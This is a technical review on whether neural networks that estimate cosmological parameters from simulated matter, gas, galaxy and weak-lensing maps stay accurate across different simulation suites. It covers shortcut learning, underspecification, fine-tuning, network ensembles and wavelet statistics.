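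*Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid, and Eagle* (Jo, Genel and colleagues, 2025) describes four simulation suites that model black holes very differently. IllustrisTNG places a black hole of about a million solar masses in every halo that grows past a certain size. SIMBA places black holes 80 times lighter, and only in galaxies that already have about three billion solar masses of stars. When a black hole feeds slowly, IllustrisTNG gives the nearby gas occasional kicks, while SIMBA drives two opposite jets. EAGLE only heats the gas.

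Black holes in Astrid kick gas much as those in IllustrisTNG do, but only when they are several times heavier. Ni, Genel and colleagues (2023) introduced the Astrid suite in *The CAMELS project* and found that, with standard settings, its feedback disturbs the distribution of matter less than feedback in IllustrisTNG or SIMBA does. When the settings vary, however, Astrid produces the widest range of outcomes of the three. In some simulations, feedback halves the power near k = 10 h/Mpc compared with gravity alone. In others, the power rises above the gravity-only level, which does not happen in IllustrisTNG or SIMBA. This happens when strong heating stunts the growth of black holes, so that too few become massive enough to push gas out.

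The four feedback settings have the same names in every suite but control different things. One sets how often black holes release energy in IllustrisTNG, how fast their jets are in SIMBA, and how strongly they heat gas in Astrid. A network trained to estimate this setting in one suite will fail on another whether or not it uses a shortcut. These differences between settings cannot explain a failure to recover Ωm or σ8.

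### Maps of total matter

An early test across suites was encouraging. Villaescusa-Navarro, Genel and colleagues (2021), in *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level*, trained a convolutional network on maps of all the matter in IllustrisTNG, including gas, stars and black holes. On new IllustrisTNG maps, its average error was 3.4 per cent for Ωm and 2.4 per cent for σ8. On SIMBA maps, the errors were only slightly larger, at 3.9 and 2.6 per cent. A second network, trained on SIMBA and tested on IllustrisTNG, had similar errors, of 4.3 and 2.7 per cent. The power spectrum of the maps gave Ωm to about 20 per cent and did not constrain σ8.

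Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for this success. If feedback hardly affected the maps, a network trained on gravity-only simulations would have worked on IllustrisTNG, but it did not. If the network trained on IllustrisTNG had learned to ignore the fine scales that feedback alters, it would have worked on gravity-only maps, but it failed there too. Retraining on maps blurred by three pixels, or about 0.3 Mpc/h, raised the error to 8.8 per cent for Ωm and 3.7 per cent for σ8, which confirmed that fine structure was useful. They concluded that training on a single recipe could make a network robust to others if the recipe's settings varied widely enough.

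Readers could also have taken the network's failure on gravity-only maps as a warning, because it showed that the network relied on fine structure whose relation to the parameters depends on how gas behaves. Its success on SIMBA showed only that this relation was similar enough in two models of galaxy formation.

Ni and colleagues tested the same network on Astrid two years later. They used simulations with standard feedback settings and with Ωm = 0.3 and σ8 = 0.8. The network recovered Ωm in all three suites, but its estimates of σ8 were biased on Astrid and, in a similar way, on Magneticum, a fifth model of galaxy formation. These parameter values are in the middle of the training range, which makes the failure for σ8 more striking and the success for Ωm less so.

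The appearance of the maps did not predict the failure. When Ni and colleagues compared simulations that started from the same initial conditions, Astrid's matter map looked more like IllustrisTNG's than SIMBA's did. They suspect that the network reads σ8 from complex features, possibly numerical ones, that IllustrisTNG and SIMBA share and the other two models lack. One numerical difference matches this split, since Astrid and Magneticum both treat gas as overlapping, smoothed particles, whereas IllustrisTNG uses a moving mesh and SIMBA a third method. With only four models, this could easily be a coincidence, and their recipes for feedback also differ.

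Success on one other simulator is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because two simulators can share a quirk, and a network that depends on it will pass on both. The network that passed on SIMBA had been tested on only one independent alternative to its training model, however many SIMBA maps the test included.

### Maps of gas

Gas responds directly to feedback, so gas maps differ more between galaxy formation models than maps of total matter do. A network trained on gas temperature maps from IllustrisTNG can estimate Ωm to about 5 per cent and σ8 to about 4 per cent when tested on the same suite. It does badly on SIMBA, especially for σ8, and a network trained on SIMBA does badly on IllustrisTNG.

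Ni and colleagues then trained one network on temperature maps from both suites. It worked well on both, but its performance dropped on Astrid, again mostly for σ8, though it still did better there than either network trained on a single suite. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on two suites pushed the network towards features that both share. They also considered whether the network classifies each map by the suite it resembles and then applies a rule specific to that suite. In that case it should have done no better on Astrid than the single-suite networks. However, a network that blended two rules with opposite biases could also have improved without finding any shared feature.

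Jo and colleagues tried to enforce the use of shared features. Their network estimates Ωm and σ8 from maps of neutral hydrogen, which several radio surveys aim to observe. They added a classifier that tries to tell from the summary whether a map came from IllustrisTNG or SIMBA. Training alternates between two steps. In one, the classifier learns to tell the suites apart. In the other, the encoder and the read-out are adjusted to lower

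L = J₁ + J₂ − βH + γI.

J₁ and J₂ measure the errors in the estimated mean and variance of the parameters. H is the classifier's error, and its minus sign means that training favours summaries the classifier cannot classify correctly. I is the mutual information between the map and the summary, and penalising it forces the encoder to compress the map. β and γ set the strength of the H and I terms.

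The method hid the origin of the maps. A standard score for telling two classes apart, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting, fell from about 0.84 without the two additions to 0.51 with them. But precision on the training suites also fell. In the best network, the error in σ8 on IllustrisTNG rose from 4.2 to 7.4 per cent.

The gains on Astrid and EAGLE, which the network had not seen in training, are less certain. The best network's error in σ8 fell by 47 per cent on Astrid and 29 per cent on EAGLE, but results varied considerably between training runs, and the averages over many networks improved much less. The table compares these averages with the error from always guessing the middle of the training range, calculated from the range itself.

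| Average relative error | Ωm, Astrid | Ωm, EAGLE | σ8, Astrid | σ8, EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the additions | 15.7% | 16.9% | 14.5% | 12.7% |
| With the additions | 14.1% | 17.9% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Always answering the middle value | Over 30% | Over 30% | About 13% | About 13% |

On average, the networks were little better at estimating σ8 on an unseen suite than a fixed guess of 0.8. The additions reduced the bias in σ8 from 0.13 to 0.02 on Astrid, but estimates that drift towards the middle of the range would also reduce it. The best network must have learned more than to guess near the middle, since its errors of about 11 and 9 per cent are below those of the fixed guess. The estimates of Ωm were informative with or without the additions.

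Jo and colleagues also measured how easily a classifier could separate each pair of suites when training did not discourage the separation. IllustrisTNG, Astrid and EAGLE were hard to tell apart, with scores just under 0.6. SIMBA, whose maps contain much more diffuse ionised gas, was easier to distinguish from all three, with scores above 0.8. The researchers caution that similar maps do not guarantee accurate estimates across suites, because accuracy depends on how the maps change with the parameters. The total-matter network, for example, worked on SIMBA but failed on Astrid, even though Astrid's maps look more like those it was trained on.

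### The properties of a single galaxy

Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, gave a network 17 properties of a single IllustrisTNG galaxy, such as its stellar mass, its size and the abundance of heavy elements in its stars. The network estimated Ωm to about 10 per cent from these properties alone, for both large and small galaxies, but could not estimate σ8.

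The two most useful properties were stellar mass and maximum rotation speed. At a given stellar mass, galaxies rotate faster when Ωm is higher, probably because they contain more dark matter. The density of ordinary matter was the same in every simulation, so the network may have been measuring the ratio of ordinary to total matter. That ratio determines Ωm only if the density of ordinary matter is known.

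The result did not carry over to another suite. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained networks on the 14 properties available in both IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. Each network recovered Ωm on its own suite but failed to do so in most simulations from the other. Decision trees failed in the same way, as did models given only three properties. When the researchers plotted the galaxies by stellar mass, rotation speed and heavy-element content, the trends with Ωm were similar in the two suites, but the regions the galaxies occupied overlapped little. They attribute the failure to this small overlap, because a network trained on one suite would often have to extrapolate on the other.

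### Catalogues of many galaxies

de Santi, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust field-level likelihood-free inference with galaxies*, had more success by giving a network less information about each galaxy. They used catalogues of about 1,000 galaxies that listed only their positions and their velocities along one direction. Their graph network links any two galaxies less than about 1.25 Mpc/h apart. It repeatedly updates each link using the galaxies at its ends, and each galaxy using its links, then pools all the galaxies into one estimate of Ωm. The links record only distances and angles, so the estimate does not change if the whole catalogue is shifted or rotated.

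They also varied the minimum stellar mass at random during training, much as Shao and colleagues had done with the minimum halo size. The results still depended heavily on the training suite.

| Training data | Error in Ωm on the training suite | Error in Ωm on other simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid, positions and velocities | 11.8% | 4.0 to 13.1% |
| SIMBA or IllustrisTNG, positions and velocities | 7.9 to 9.7% | 4.6 to 46.1% |
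| Astrid, with stellar masses added | 9.6% | 10.7 to 20.7% |

The network trained on Astrid also worked on IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Magneticum and EAGLE. The networks trained on SIMBA and IllustrisTNG were more accurate on the simulations they were trained on but unreliable on others, with R² as low as −2.9. The comparison slightly favours the Astrid network, because de Santi and colleagues removed five badly wrong estimates when scoring it (one on Astrid and four on Magneticum) and none when scoring the others. Five estimates are far too few to account for the difference.

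### Coverage of the training range

Astrid's main advantage may be the variety of its catalogues, which contain from about 30 to 5,000 galaxies. SIMBA and IllustrisTNG cover much narrower ranges. Magneticum catalogues contain 3,655 galaxies on average, compared with 1,093 in SIMBA and 737 in IllustrisTNG. The networks trained on SIMBA and IllustrisTNG did worst on Magneticum, and de Santi and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation, since neither network had been trained on catalogues with so many galaxies.

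They tested the explanation by raising the minimum stellar mass in the Magneticum catalogues, which left fewer galaxies. The estimates improved until they were about as good as those on the other unfamiliar suites. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between galaxy counts and errors, but raising the minimum mass also changed the kind of galaxy in the catalogues, because it removed the smallest ones. Deleting galaxies at random would have separated the two effects. The number of galaxies also cannot explain all of the errors, because the SIMBA and IllustrisTNG networks remained less reliable than the Astrid network even on suites with ordinary counts.

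Despite the wide coverage of its training data, the Astrid network did worse on most other simulations once it also received stellar masses. Its error on Astrid fell from 11.8 to 9.6 per cent, but R² on the other simulations dropped to as little as 0.24, and its stated uncertainties became much too small. Some scores improved on Magneticum. De Santi and colleagues point out that comparing only Astrid and Magneticum could have suggested that adding stellar mass made the network both more precise and more accurate.

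Another way to widen coverage is to vary more parameters within one model of galaxy formation. Ni and colleagues introduced 1,024 IllustrisTNG simulations that vary 28 parameters instead of six. A network trained on total-matter maps from these simulations still estimated Ωm to 3 per cent, but the error in σ8 rose from 2.4 to 6 per cent, perhaps because some of the added parameters change the maps in ways that resemble a change in σ8. When de Santi and colleagues trained their graph network on this set, it still did not work well on the other suites.

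The size of the box also limits coverage. Every CAMELS box has exactly the average density of its universe, but a region of that size in the real universe can be denser or emptier. de Santi and colleagues cut 100 cubes of the same size from a much larger IllustrisTNG simulation and applied a version of the Astrid network retrained for cubes with open edges. The average error was about 25 per cent, and 35 of the 100 estimates were off by more than about 3.7 times their stated uncertainty. These failures occurred even though the network had transferred between five models of galaxy formation, including IllustrisTNG.

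A second generation of CAMELS simulations addresses both limits for one recipe, IllustrisTNG. *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS* (Genel, Jo and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,192 simulations in boxes with eight times the volume. Most of these simulations vary 35 parameters at once. One of the new parameters is the softening length of gravity, a purely numerical setting. Varying it is a form of domain randomisation against the kind of bias that gravity codes alone can cause. Typical galaxies in the original set differ noticeably from those in the wider sets, which shows how little of IllustrisTNG's own range the original six parameters covered.

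Larger boxes add less information than their volume suggests. If the eight parts of a large box were independent, errors would shrink by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Genel and colleagues found that, with the power spectrum, the error in σ8 shrank by a factor of only 1.3 and the error in Ωm barely changed. They attribute this to gravity, which links fluctuations on different scales so that the added volume partly repeats information already in a smaller box. Because the new suite uses only the IllustrisTNG recipe, it can broaden a training set but can't show whether a network will work on another recipe.

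### Shortcuts and unsettled physics

The clearest shortcut among these failures is the use of stellar mass in the galaxy catalogues. Galaxy positions and velocities alone had given accurate estimates of Ωm on every suite. Adding stellar mass improved the estimates by about two percentage points on Astrid, the training suite, but made them worse on most other simulations. This case meets all three parts of the working test for a shortcut, including the neglect of another useful cue (here, positions and velocities), which is hard to establish in the other cases.

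The single-galaxy failure fits extrapolation better. IllustrisTNG and SIMBA produce different galaxies, and no experiment has identified a set of galaxy properties that gives Ωm correctly in both. Ni and colleagues report that in later research on individual galaxies, networks trained on Astrid again transferred best, which supports the idea that coverage matters. But the galaxies differ because of physics that astronomers have not settled. A network cannot learn from simulations alone which recipe is closer to the truth, so an estimate of Ωm from one galaxy would need to include the uncertainty about feedback.

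Gas temperature is an intermediate case. Feedback heats gas directly, so part of the disagreement between suites is real uncertainty about physics. Training on two suites improved results on Astrid, which suggests that the maps also contain a more general cue that the single-suite networks underused. The evidence is weaker than for stellar mass because the combined network was also trained on a wider range of maps and still predicted σ8 poorly.

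It is still unclear why the network fails for σ8 from total-matter maps. The relation between the network's cue and σ8 evidently changes in Astrid and Magneticum, but this could come from feedback or from numerical method, and nobody has shown that the network failed to use a better cue. A simple test would be to apply the networks that Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained on blurred maps to Astrid. If those networks recovered σ8, there would be a coarser cue that is valid in both suites and that the original network did not use. Refitting the read-out on Astrid with the encoder frozen would then show whether the original summary had lost information about σ8 or had only become miscalibrated.

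## Networks trained on cheap simulations, compared with the power spectrum

The tests on gravity codes and galaxy formation models revealed biased answers but did not measure how much information the summaries had lost. To measure that loss directly, Sáez-Casares and colleagues trained 20 convolutional networks on coarse simulations of cosmic structure, froze them, and rebuilt the read-out using simulations that each take about a thousand times more computing. They then compared the resulting posteriors with those from the power spectrum of the same simulated universes.

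### Coarse simulations for the encoder, fine ones for the read-out

Both sets of simulations use the same particle-mesh code, which calculates gravity on a fixed grid, and fill a box 328 Mpc/h on a side. The coarse simulations follow 128³ particles on a force grid with cells 1.28 Mpc/h wide. The fine ones follow 512³ particles with cells a quarter of that width. The researchers placed the matter on a grid of 64³ cells, each about 5 Mpc/h wide, before passing it to the networks. This removed structure finer than about k = 0.6 h/Mpc, so the networks received only scales much larger than those where differences between gravity codes caused problems.

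| Simulations | Number | CPU hours for each | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, varied parameters | 8,192 | About 0.07 | Training and testing the encoders |
| Fine, varied parameters | 256 | About 70 | Predicting the summary at each parameter value |
| Fine, one set of parameters | 1,000 | About 70 | Measuring the noise in the summary |

The whole coarse set took about 570 CPU hours to run, as much as eight fine simulations. Running the same number of fine simulations for training would have taken about 570,000 CPU hours. The read-out still needed 1,256 fine simulations, or about 88,000 CPU hours, but the power spectrum needed them too, since its predictions also came from simulations.

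Each network estimates five cosmological parameters, but the box is too small to constrain three of them. Sáez-Casares and colleagues kept only the estimates of Ωm and σ8, so each network contributes two numbers to the summary. The networks differ in architecture, with one to five blocks of layers, one or two convolutional layers per block, and five or ten filters in the first block.

The read-out uses a Gaussian likelihood,

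ln L(θ) = −½ (t − m(θ))ᵀ C⁻¹ (t − m(θ)) + constant,

where t is the summary of the data, m(θ) is the summary that an interpolator predicts for parameters θ, and C is a covariance matrix that includes both noise and the interpolator's errors. Both m and C come entirely from fine simulations, so if a frozen network always puts σ8 too low by 0.1 on them, t and m(θ) are low by the same amount and the error cancels. If the network's output hardly responds to σ8, m(θ) is nearly flat and the posterior is wide. As in the two-number example, the rebuilt read-out removes the bias but cannot restore lost information.

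This argument requires the likelihood to be correct. To check that the summaries follow a Gaussian distribution, Sáez-Casares and colleagues measured how far each of the 1,000 fine simulations with fixed parameters fell from their mean, in units of the covariance. They dropped the one network out of 20 that failed. The check covers only one set of parameter values, but the likelihood assumes the noise is the same for all of them. The simulated observation also shares its initial conditions with the simulations behind the interpolator, which cancels most of the random scatter that could have moved the posterior. The conclusion that there is no bias therefore rests mainly on the argument, and a coverage test over many parameter values would be useful.

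### One network and nineteen

In early trials, networks with similar accuracy on coarse simulations gave very different posteriors on fine ones. Many did worse than the power spectrum, which had not happened on the coarse simulations. The researchers therefore joined the outputs of several networks into one longer summary, and compared three ways of choosing the networks:

- **Error on the source.** Rank the networks by their squared error on 512 held-out coarse simulations. This needs no fine simulations.
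- **Individual posterior volume.** Rank them by the posterior volume that each achieves alone on fine simulations.
- **Greedy search.** Start with the network that has the smallest volume on fine simulations, then repeatedly add whichever one shrinks the joint posterior most.

The last two methods need target simulations, but the read-out requires those anyway, so the only extra computation is repeating the inference. A greedy search through all 19 networks takes 190 runs, whereas trying every combination would take more than 500,000.

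| Summary | Selection | Posterior volume relative to the power spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Lowest error on coarse simulations | About 3 |
| One network | Smallest volume on fine simulations | 0.90 |
| 19 networks joined | None beyond the Gaussian check | 0.16 |
| 19 networks and the power spectrum | None beyond the Gaussian check | 0.14 |

The network with the best source score was much worse than the power spectrum on the target. The best single network there was only slightly better than the power spectrum, and its error on Ωm was wider. All 19 networks together reduced the errors on both parameters to less than half those of the power spectrum. Adding the power spectrum to them lowered the volume by only another 12.5 per cent, so the combined networks already contained most of its information.

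With 15 networks, the greedy search came within 3 per cent of its smallest volume. Ranking by source error took more networks, and ranking by individual volume took all 19. Choosing the networks that do best alone works poorly if they all carry much the same information.

Some of the factor of three may come from the interpolator for the network's summary rather than from the encoder. The interpolator's error was typically about a quarter of the noise in the summary, but for some outputs it equalled or exceeded the noise. The power spectrum's interpolator was usually at least as accurate. The networks' posteriors also tightened as the number of simulations used to build the interpolator rose from 64 to 256, which suggests that more simulations would recover some of the apparent loss.

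The power spectrum also had an advantage unrelated to being designed by hand. It entered the read-out as ten numbers, which the likelihood could weight to suit the fine simulations. A single network supplied only two, and training on the coarse simulations had already fixed how those two combined the available cues. A fairer comparison would train a network on coarse simulations to compress the power spectrum to two numbers, then freeze that network too. No one trained a network on the fine simulations, so it is unknown how much information the 19 networks still miss.

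### Why joined summaries recover information

The two-number example from the first section shows how a second network can help. The encoder there computes s = (x1 + 100·x2)/101, which is the best single summary in the source, but x2 is pure noise in the target. Suppose that a second encoder settles on slightly different weights:

s′ = (x1 + 50·x2) / 51

In the source, s′ has a Fisher information of 100.04, about 1 per cent below the 101 of s. Held-out scores would hardly distinguish the two. In the target, each is poor on its own, with a smallest standard deviation of about 10 for s and 5.1 for s′. But a read-out that receives both can calculate

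102·s′ − 101·s = x1,

which brings the standard deviation down to 1, the best possible value in the target. In the source, adding s′ to s gains nothing. Averaging the two summaries doesn't work nearly as well, since the average still mixes x1 with a large multiple of x2 and gives a standard deviation of 6.8. Sáez-Casares and colleagues likewise found that averages over their networks helped less than joining the outputs.

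The subtraction depends on small differences between large, similar terms, so it is sensitive to errors in the read-out. If the predictions for s and s′ have independent errors a quarter as large as the noise, the smallest standard deviation from the pair rises from 1 to about 3.3. An ensemble therefore still needs enough target simulations to predict its summaries accurately.

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, made a similar argument for neural networks in general. If two encoders each reach the lowest possible error on the source data, joining them cannot lower that error, but it may lower the error on different data. They also argue that training tends to discard features that are redundant in the source data. In one experiment, a slight penalty on large weights raised a network's accuracy on its original image set from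 91 to 95 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on another set, with only the read-out refitted, from 50 to 29 per cent.

They then trained identical networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They froze the networks and fitted a linear read-out to identify species in a different collection. Joining four networks raised accuracy on ImageNet from 75.6 to 78.2 per cent, and on the species task from 37.9 to 46.6 per cent. A network with the same four-part structure but trained as a single unit reached only 41.9 per cent on the species task, so the benefit came largely from training the parts separately, not just from the longer summary. The species task used new labels, so it required features that training on ImageNet might never have rewarded, whereas in the cosmological case the parameters stay the same and only the simulations change.

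### Dark matter haloes

Sáez-Casares and colleagues also applied their networks, without retraining, to halo catalogues from the gravity code ECOSMOG. ECOSMOG is based on Ramses, the code on which the network trained on Gadget had failed, and each simulation took about 700 CPU hours. The researchers rebuilt the read-out from halo catalogues at 80 sets of parameter values, averaging 64 simulations for each.

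With all 20 networks, the posterior volume was 0.60 times the power spectrum's when the box held about 35,000 haloes. The ratio rose to 0.68 with 11,000 haloes and 0.83 with 3,500. Sparser catalogues contain less of the fine structure that gives networks their advantage. That advantage was also slightly smaller at an earlier cosmic time, when matter had clumped less.

The joined summary thus remained useful on a kind of data that none of the networks was trained on. The test was easier than a real galaxy survey in one respect, because the simulations fixed how haloes trace the underlying matter. In a survey, astronomers have to fit that relation along with the cosmology, and changes in it can resemble changes in σ8.

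### Underspecification

The spread between networks that score alike on the source is known in machine learning as underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the source. Which of these models it returns is more or less arbitrary, depending for instance on the random seed, but may greatly affect performance on other data. They found evidence of this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

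They contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which the best model for the source has to use a cue that will later fail. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which could draw on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model had to use them. Models trained in the same way should all share a structural defect, whereas underspecification makes their performance vary.

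Among the cosmological networks, the one with the lowest error on coarse simulations gave more than three times the posterior volume of the best one on fine simulations. But the networks also had different architectures, and a network with five blocks combines information over larger distances than a network with one. D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification with the model and the training data held fixed, so differences caused by architecture don't count. Training one architecture with 20 random seeds would show how much of the variation remains when the architecture is fixed.

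Underspecification also doesn't explain all of the loss. Even the best single network had more than five times the posterior volume of the joined set, so choosing a better network would have recovered only a little of the information. The two-number example contains both kinds of failure. The best summary for the source, s, is unique up to rescaling and loses nearly all the information in the target, which is a structural failure. Nearly optimal summaries such as s′ score almost the same in the source but carry up to several times more information in the target, which produces the spread.

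A shortcut is a likely cause of the factor of three. The power spectrum comes from the same simulations and predicts the parameters in both the coarse and the fine sets, yet the network with the best source score retained less of that information than a hand-designed statistic did. The gravity-code experiment lacked this kind of evidence that a network had neglected a useful cue. The evidence is still incomplete because nobody has identified the cue that the network used instead, and the interpolator's errors and the power spectrum's length of ten numbers both bias the comparison against the network.

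### Retraining on a few target simulations

Fine-tuning continues training the encoder on a small number of target simulations instead of freezing it. In *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology*, Saoulis, Piras and colleagues (2025) trained a network on gravity-only maps from CAMELS and fine-tuned it on dark matter maps from IllustrisTNG. Without fine-tuning, the network did extremely badly. With 800 target maps, equivalent to about 53 simulations, it gave accurate and well-calibrated posteriors for Ωm and σ8. A network trained from scratch needed 6,400 maps to be as well calibrated. For a harder problem with five cosmological parameters, fine-tuning reduced the number of maps needed by a factor of 10 to 15.

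With only 200 or 400 maps, the fine-tuned posteriors were too narrow. To find out why, Saoulis and colleagues froze the fine-tuned encoders and refitted the read-out on 12,000 target maps. This improved the posteriors for the encoder fine-tuned on 200 maps, so the read-out had caused much of the problem there. Refitting made little difference for encoders fine-tuned on larger sets. The small remaining difference in performance from a network trained on the full target set came from the encoder.

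Saoulis, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Field-level weak lensing cosmology with 60 simulations using multifidelity simulation-based inference*, repeated the approach with realistic mock weak lensing maps. Their source simulations were random fields with approximately the right power spectrum, and their targets were full gravity simulations. They compared fine-tuning the whole network with freezing the encoder and fine-tuning only the read-out. Fine-tuning the whole network worked much better when target simulations were scarce. With all 530 target simulations, the frozen encoder performed almost as well, so it must have kept almost all the information that the fine-tuned encoder could extract.

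This looks like the opposite of what Sáez-Casares and colleagues found for single networks, but the encoders were very different. The weak-lensing summary had 16 numbers, while each of the other networks produced two. Its training maximised the mutual information between the summary and the parameters. Half of the 16 numbers came from a separate network trained only on the power spectrum, which guarded against losing the power spectrum's information. The source and target maps also looked the same to the eye once the researchers had added survey effects. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

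The weak-lensing experiment also used an ensemble, but to improve calibration. The researchers fine-tuned nine copies of one network on different splits of the target simulations and averaged their posteriors. The averaged posteriors were less overconfident, and 60 target simulations were enough for good calibration, compared with at least 120 for a single network. Averaging posteriors mainly corrects the read-out, whereas joining summaries, as in the coarse-simulation experiment, gives the read-out cues that a single encoder has combined or dropped.

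Fine-tuning a pretrained network can reduce the number of target simulations needed, even when the input is a power spectrum. Yamamoto and Bayer (2026), in *FastPM*, pretrained networks on the power spectra of fast gravity simulations and fine-tuned them on CAMELS. These networks needed only 5 to 15 per cent as many CAMELS simulations to reach a given accuracy as networks without pretraining. The most useful comparison when computing is limited used 2,000 fast simulations, which together took less computing than one CAMELS simulation with gas and stars. Pretraining on them reduced the computing needed for the training simulations by a factor of 4.7 to 8.8.

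Those figures exclude a validation set of 100 further CAMELS simulations, which the researchers used to choose settings such as the learning rate. For gravity-only spectra, the network trained from scratch needed about 280 simulations, and the pretrained one fewer than 30. Adding the 100 to both would shrink the reduction in computing from almost ninefold to about threefold. A smaller validation set might preserve more of the reduction, but the researchers did not test one.

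### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining can also make results worse than training from scratch, which is called negative transfer. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) pretrained networks on 22,000 simulations of the standard cosmological model with massless neutrinos, then fine-tuned them on simulations with massive neutrinos. Massive neutrinos suppress the clustering of matter on small scales, much as a lower σ8 does. A network that has learned to associate this suppression with σ8 must partly unlearn the association before it can measure the neutrino mass.

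With the ordinary power spectrum as input, pretraining reduced the number of neutrino simulations needed for a given total error by almost a factor of ten. The researchers also tried a marked power spectrum, which weights each region by its local density and is much more sensitive to neutrino mass. With this input, pretraining still lowered the total error over all parameters, but it raised the errors on σ8 and on the neutrino mass, the parameter that represented new physics.

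The results depended considerably on the network's design. The best version had spare outputs that the pretraining objective ignored and that could later represent the new parameters. Another version kept the pretrained weights frozen and added a new read-out. It did about as well as the others with fewer than 100 neutrino simulations, but given enough simulations it was the worst, with a higher total error than a network trained from scratch. Krishnaraj and colleagues warn that pretraining on the standard model could hinder the discovery of new physics. The errors they measured in parameter estimates are evidence of a loss of sensitivity to neutrino mass, but they do not show that a network would miss a real signal altogether.

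Effects that look alike do not always cause negative transfer. Feedback from stars and black holes can also imitate a change in σ8, yet Yamamoto and Bayer saw no harm from pretraining on simulations without feedback. In the weak-lensing experiment, pretraining tightened the constraints on Ωm and σ8 but slightly weakened those on a parameter that describes how galaxies align with their surroundings. Saoulis and colleagues speculate that this may be negative transfer, perhaps because the random fields used for pretraining lacked realistic haloes.

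## Trained networks and fixed wavelet statistics on weak-lensing maps

The power spectrum captures all the information in a map only if the map is a Gaussian random field, so a network can beat it fairly easily. Wavelet statistics also have no trained parts, but they are a stronger baseline because they capture much of the non-Gaussian structure that gravity creates. Cosmologists have applied both wavelet statistics and trained networks to simulated weak-lensing maps, so the two can be compared.

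### Weak-lensing maps

Matter between Earth and a distant galaxy distorts the galaxy's image by about 1 per cent. Nobody knows the galaxy's undistorted shape, so astronomers average the shapes of many galaxies in each small area of sky to measure the distortion, known as shear. From the shear they reconstruct a map of the convergence, κ, a weighted sum of the matter along each line of sight:

κ(n) = ∫ q(χ) δ(χ, n) dχ.

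Here n is a direction on the sky, χ is distance, δ is the fractional excess of matter over the cosmic average, and the weight q depends on how far away the galaxies are. Surveys usually sort the galaxies into several distance bins and make one map for each. Nearby matter lies in front of the galaxies in every bin, so the maps share much of their structure.

The galaxies' own shapes add noise. The first three years of the Dark Energy Survey provide about 100 million usable galaxies over 4,143 square degrees. With four distance bins and pixels 7 arcminutes wide, each pixel averages roughly 65 galaxies, so the noise per pixel is about 0.03, or three times a typical distortion.

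A uniform sheet of matter produces no shear, so no survey can measure the average of the convergence κ, but a map taken directly from a simulation has a definite average. In *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results*, the survey team therefore converted its simulated maps to shear and back with the method used on the real data, and set the average to zero.

### The scattering transform

A wavelet is a short ripple with a particular size and direction, whose values average to zero. Craigie, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Balanced Field Summaries of the Large-Scale Structure*, describe how the scattering transform applies wavelets to a map in two rounds:

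1. Convolve the map with a wavelet of size j₁. The result is far from zero where the map has structure of that size and direction.
2. Take the absolute value of every pixel. Without this step, positive and negative values would cancel in the next one.
3. Average over the map. This gives a first-order coefficient, which measures the amount of structure of size j₁.
4. Go back to the map from step 2, convolve it with a wavelet of a larger size j₂, take absolute values again and average. This gives a second-order coefficient, which measures how strongly structures of size j₁ cluster on the scale j₂.

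In symbols, with ⋆ for convolution, ψ for a wavelet and ⟨ ⟩ for an average over the map,

S₁ = ⟨|κ ⋆ ψ₁|⟩ and S₂ = ⟨||κ ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂|⟩.

Averaging over directions shortens the list further. Eight sizes give 8 first-order coefficients and 28 second-order ones, and the average of the map brings the total to 37 numbers. The steps resemble the layers of a convolutional network, except that the filters are fixed in advance.

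### The starlet ℓ1-norm

The starlet ℓ1-norm uses round wavelets and keeps more detail about how bright the structures are. Tersenov, Guerrini and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating baryonic effects in weak lensing with higher-order statistics*, compute it as follows:

1. Smooth the map by successively larger amounts, doubling the width each time.
2. Subtract each smoothed map from the one before it. Each difference contains structure from one band of sizes, and the bands add up to the original map once the smoothest version is included.
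3. Divide each pixel in a band by the noise expected there, to get its signal-to-noise ratio.
4. Sort the pixels into 40 bins by this ratio, from −10 to 10, and add up the absolute values of the undivided pixels in each bin.

The result is a weighted histogram for each band. Bins with a positive ratio mostly describe clusters and filaments, and those with a negative ratio describe voids. Tersenov and colleagues used four bands, with sizes of about 10, 20, 40 and 80 arcminutes. They also tested starlet peak counts, which start from the same bands but count only pixels brighter than all eight neighbours.

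### What fixed filters protect against

The argument for fixed features is that the encoder isn't trained on simulations, so it cannot have fitted a simulator's quirks. Lin, Joachimi and McEwen (2024) make this argument for the scattering transform in *Simulation-based inference with scattering representations*. They computed 37 scattering coefficients for slices of the Quijote gravity simulations and trained a flexible read-out on them. For one mock observation, the error in σ8 was 0.018 with the scattering coefficients and 0.046 with the power spectrum.

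Lin and colleagues describe the method as resilient to covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use. They argue for this resilience but did not test it. They used only Quijote, so their results show how well the coefficients work on the same simulator used to train the read-out.

The argument holds for the encoder but not for the read-out. In the two-number example from the first section, a fixed feature that passed on x1 and x2 separately would lose no information in the target. But a read-out fitted on the source would still rely almost entirely on x2, and would be as badly biased as the network's. Fixing the encoder also gives only partial protection, because researchers often choose a statistic and its settings by how well it performs on their simulations.

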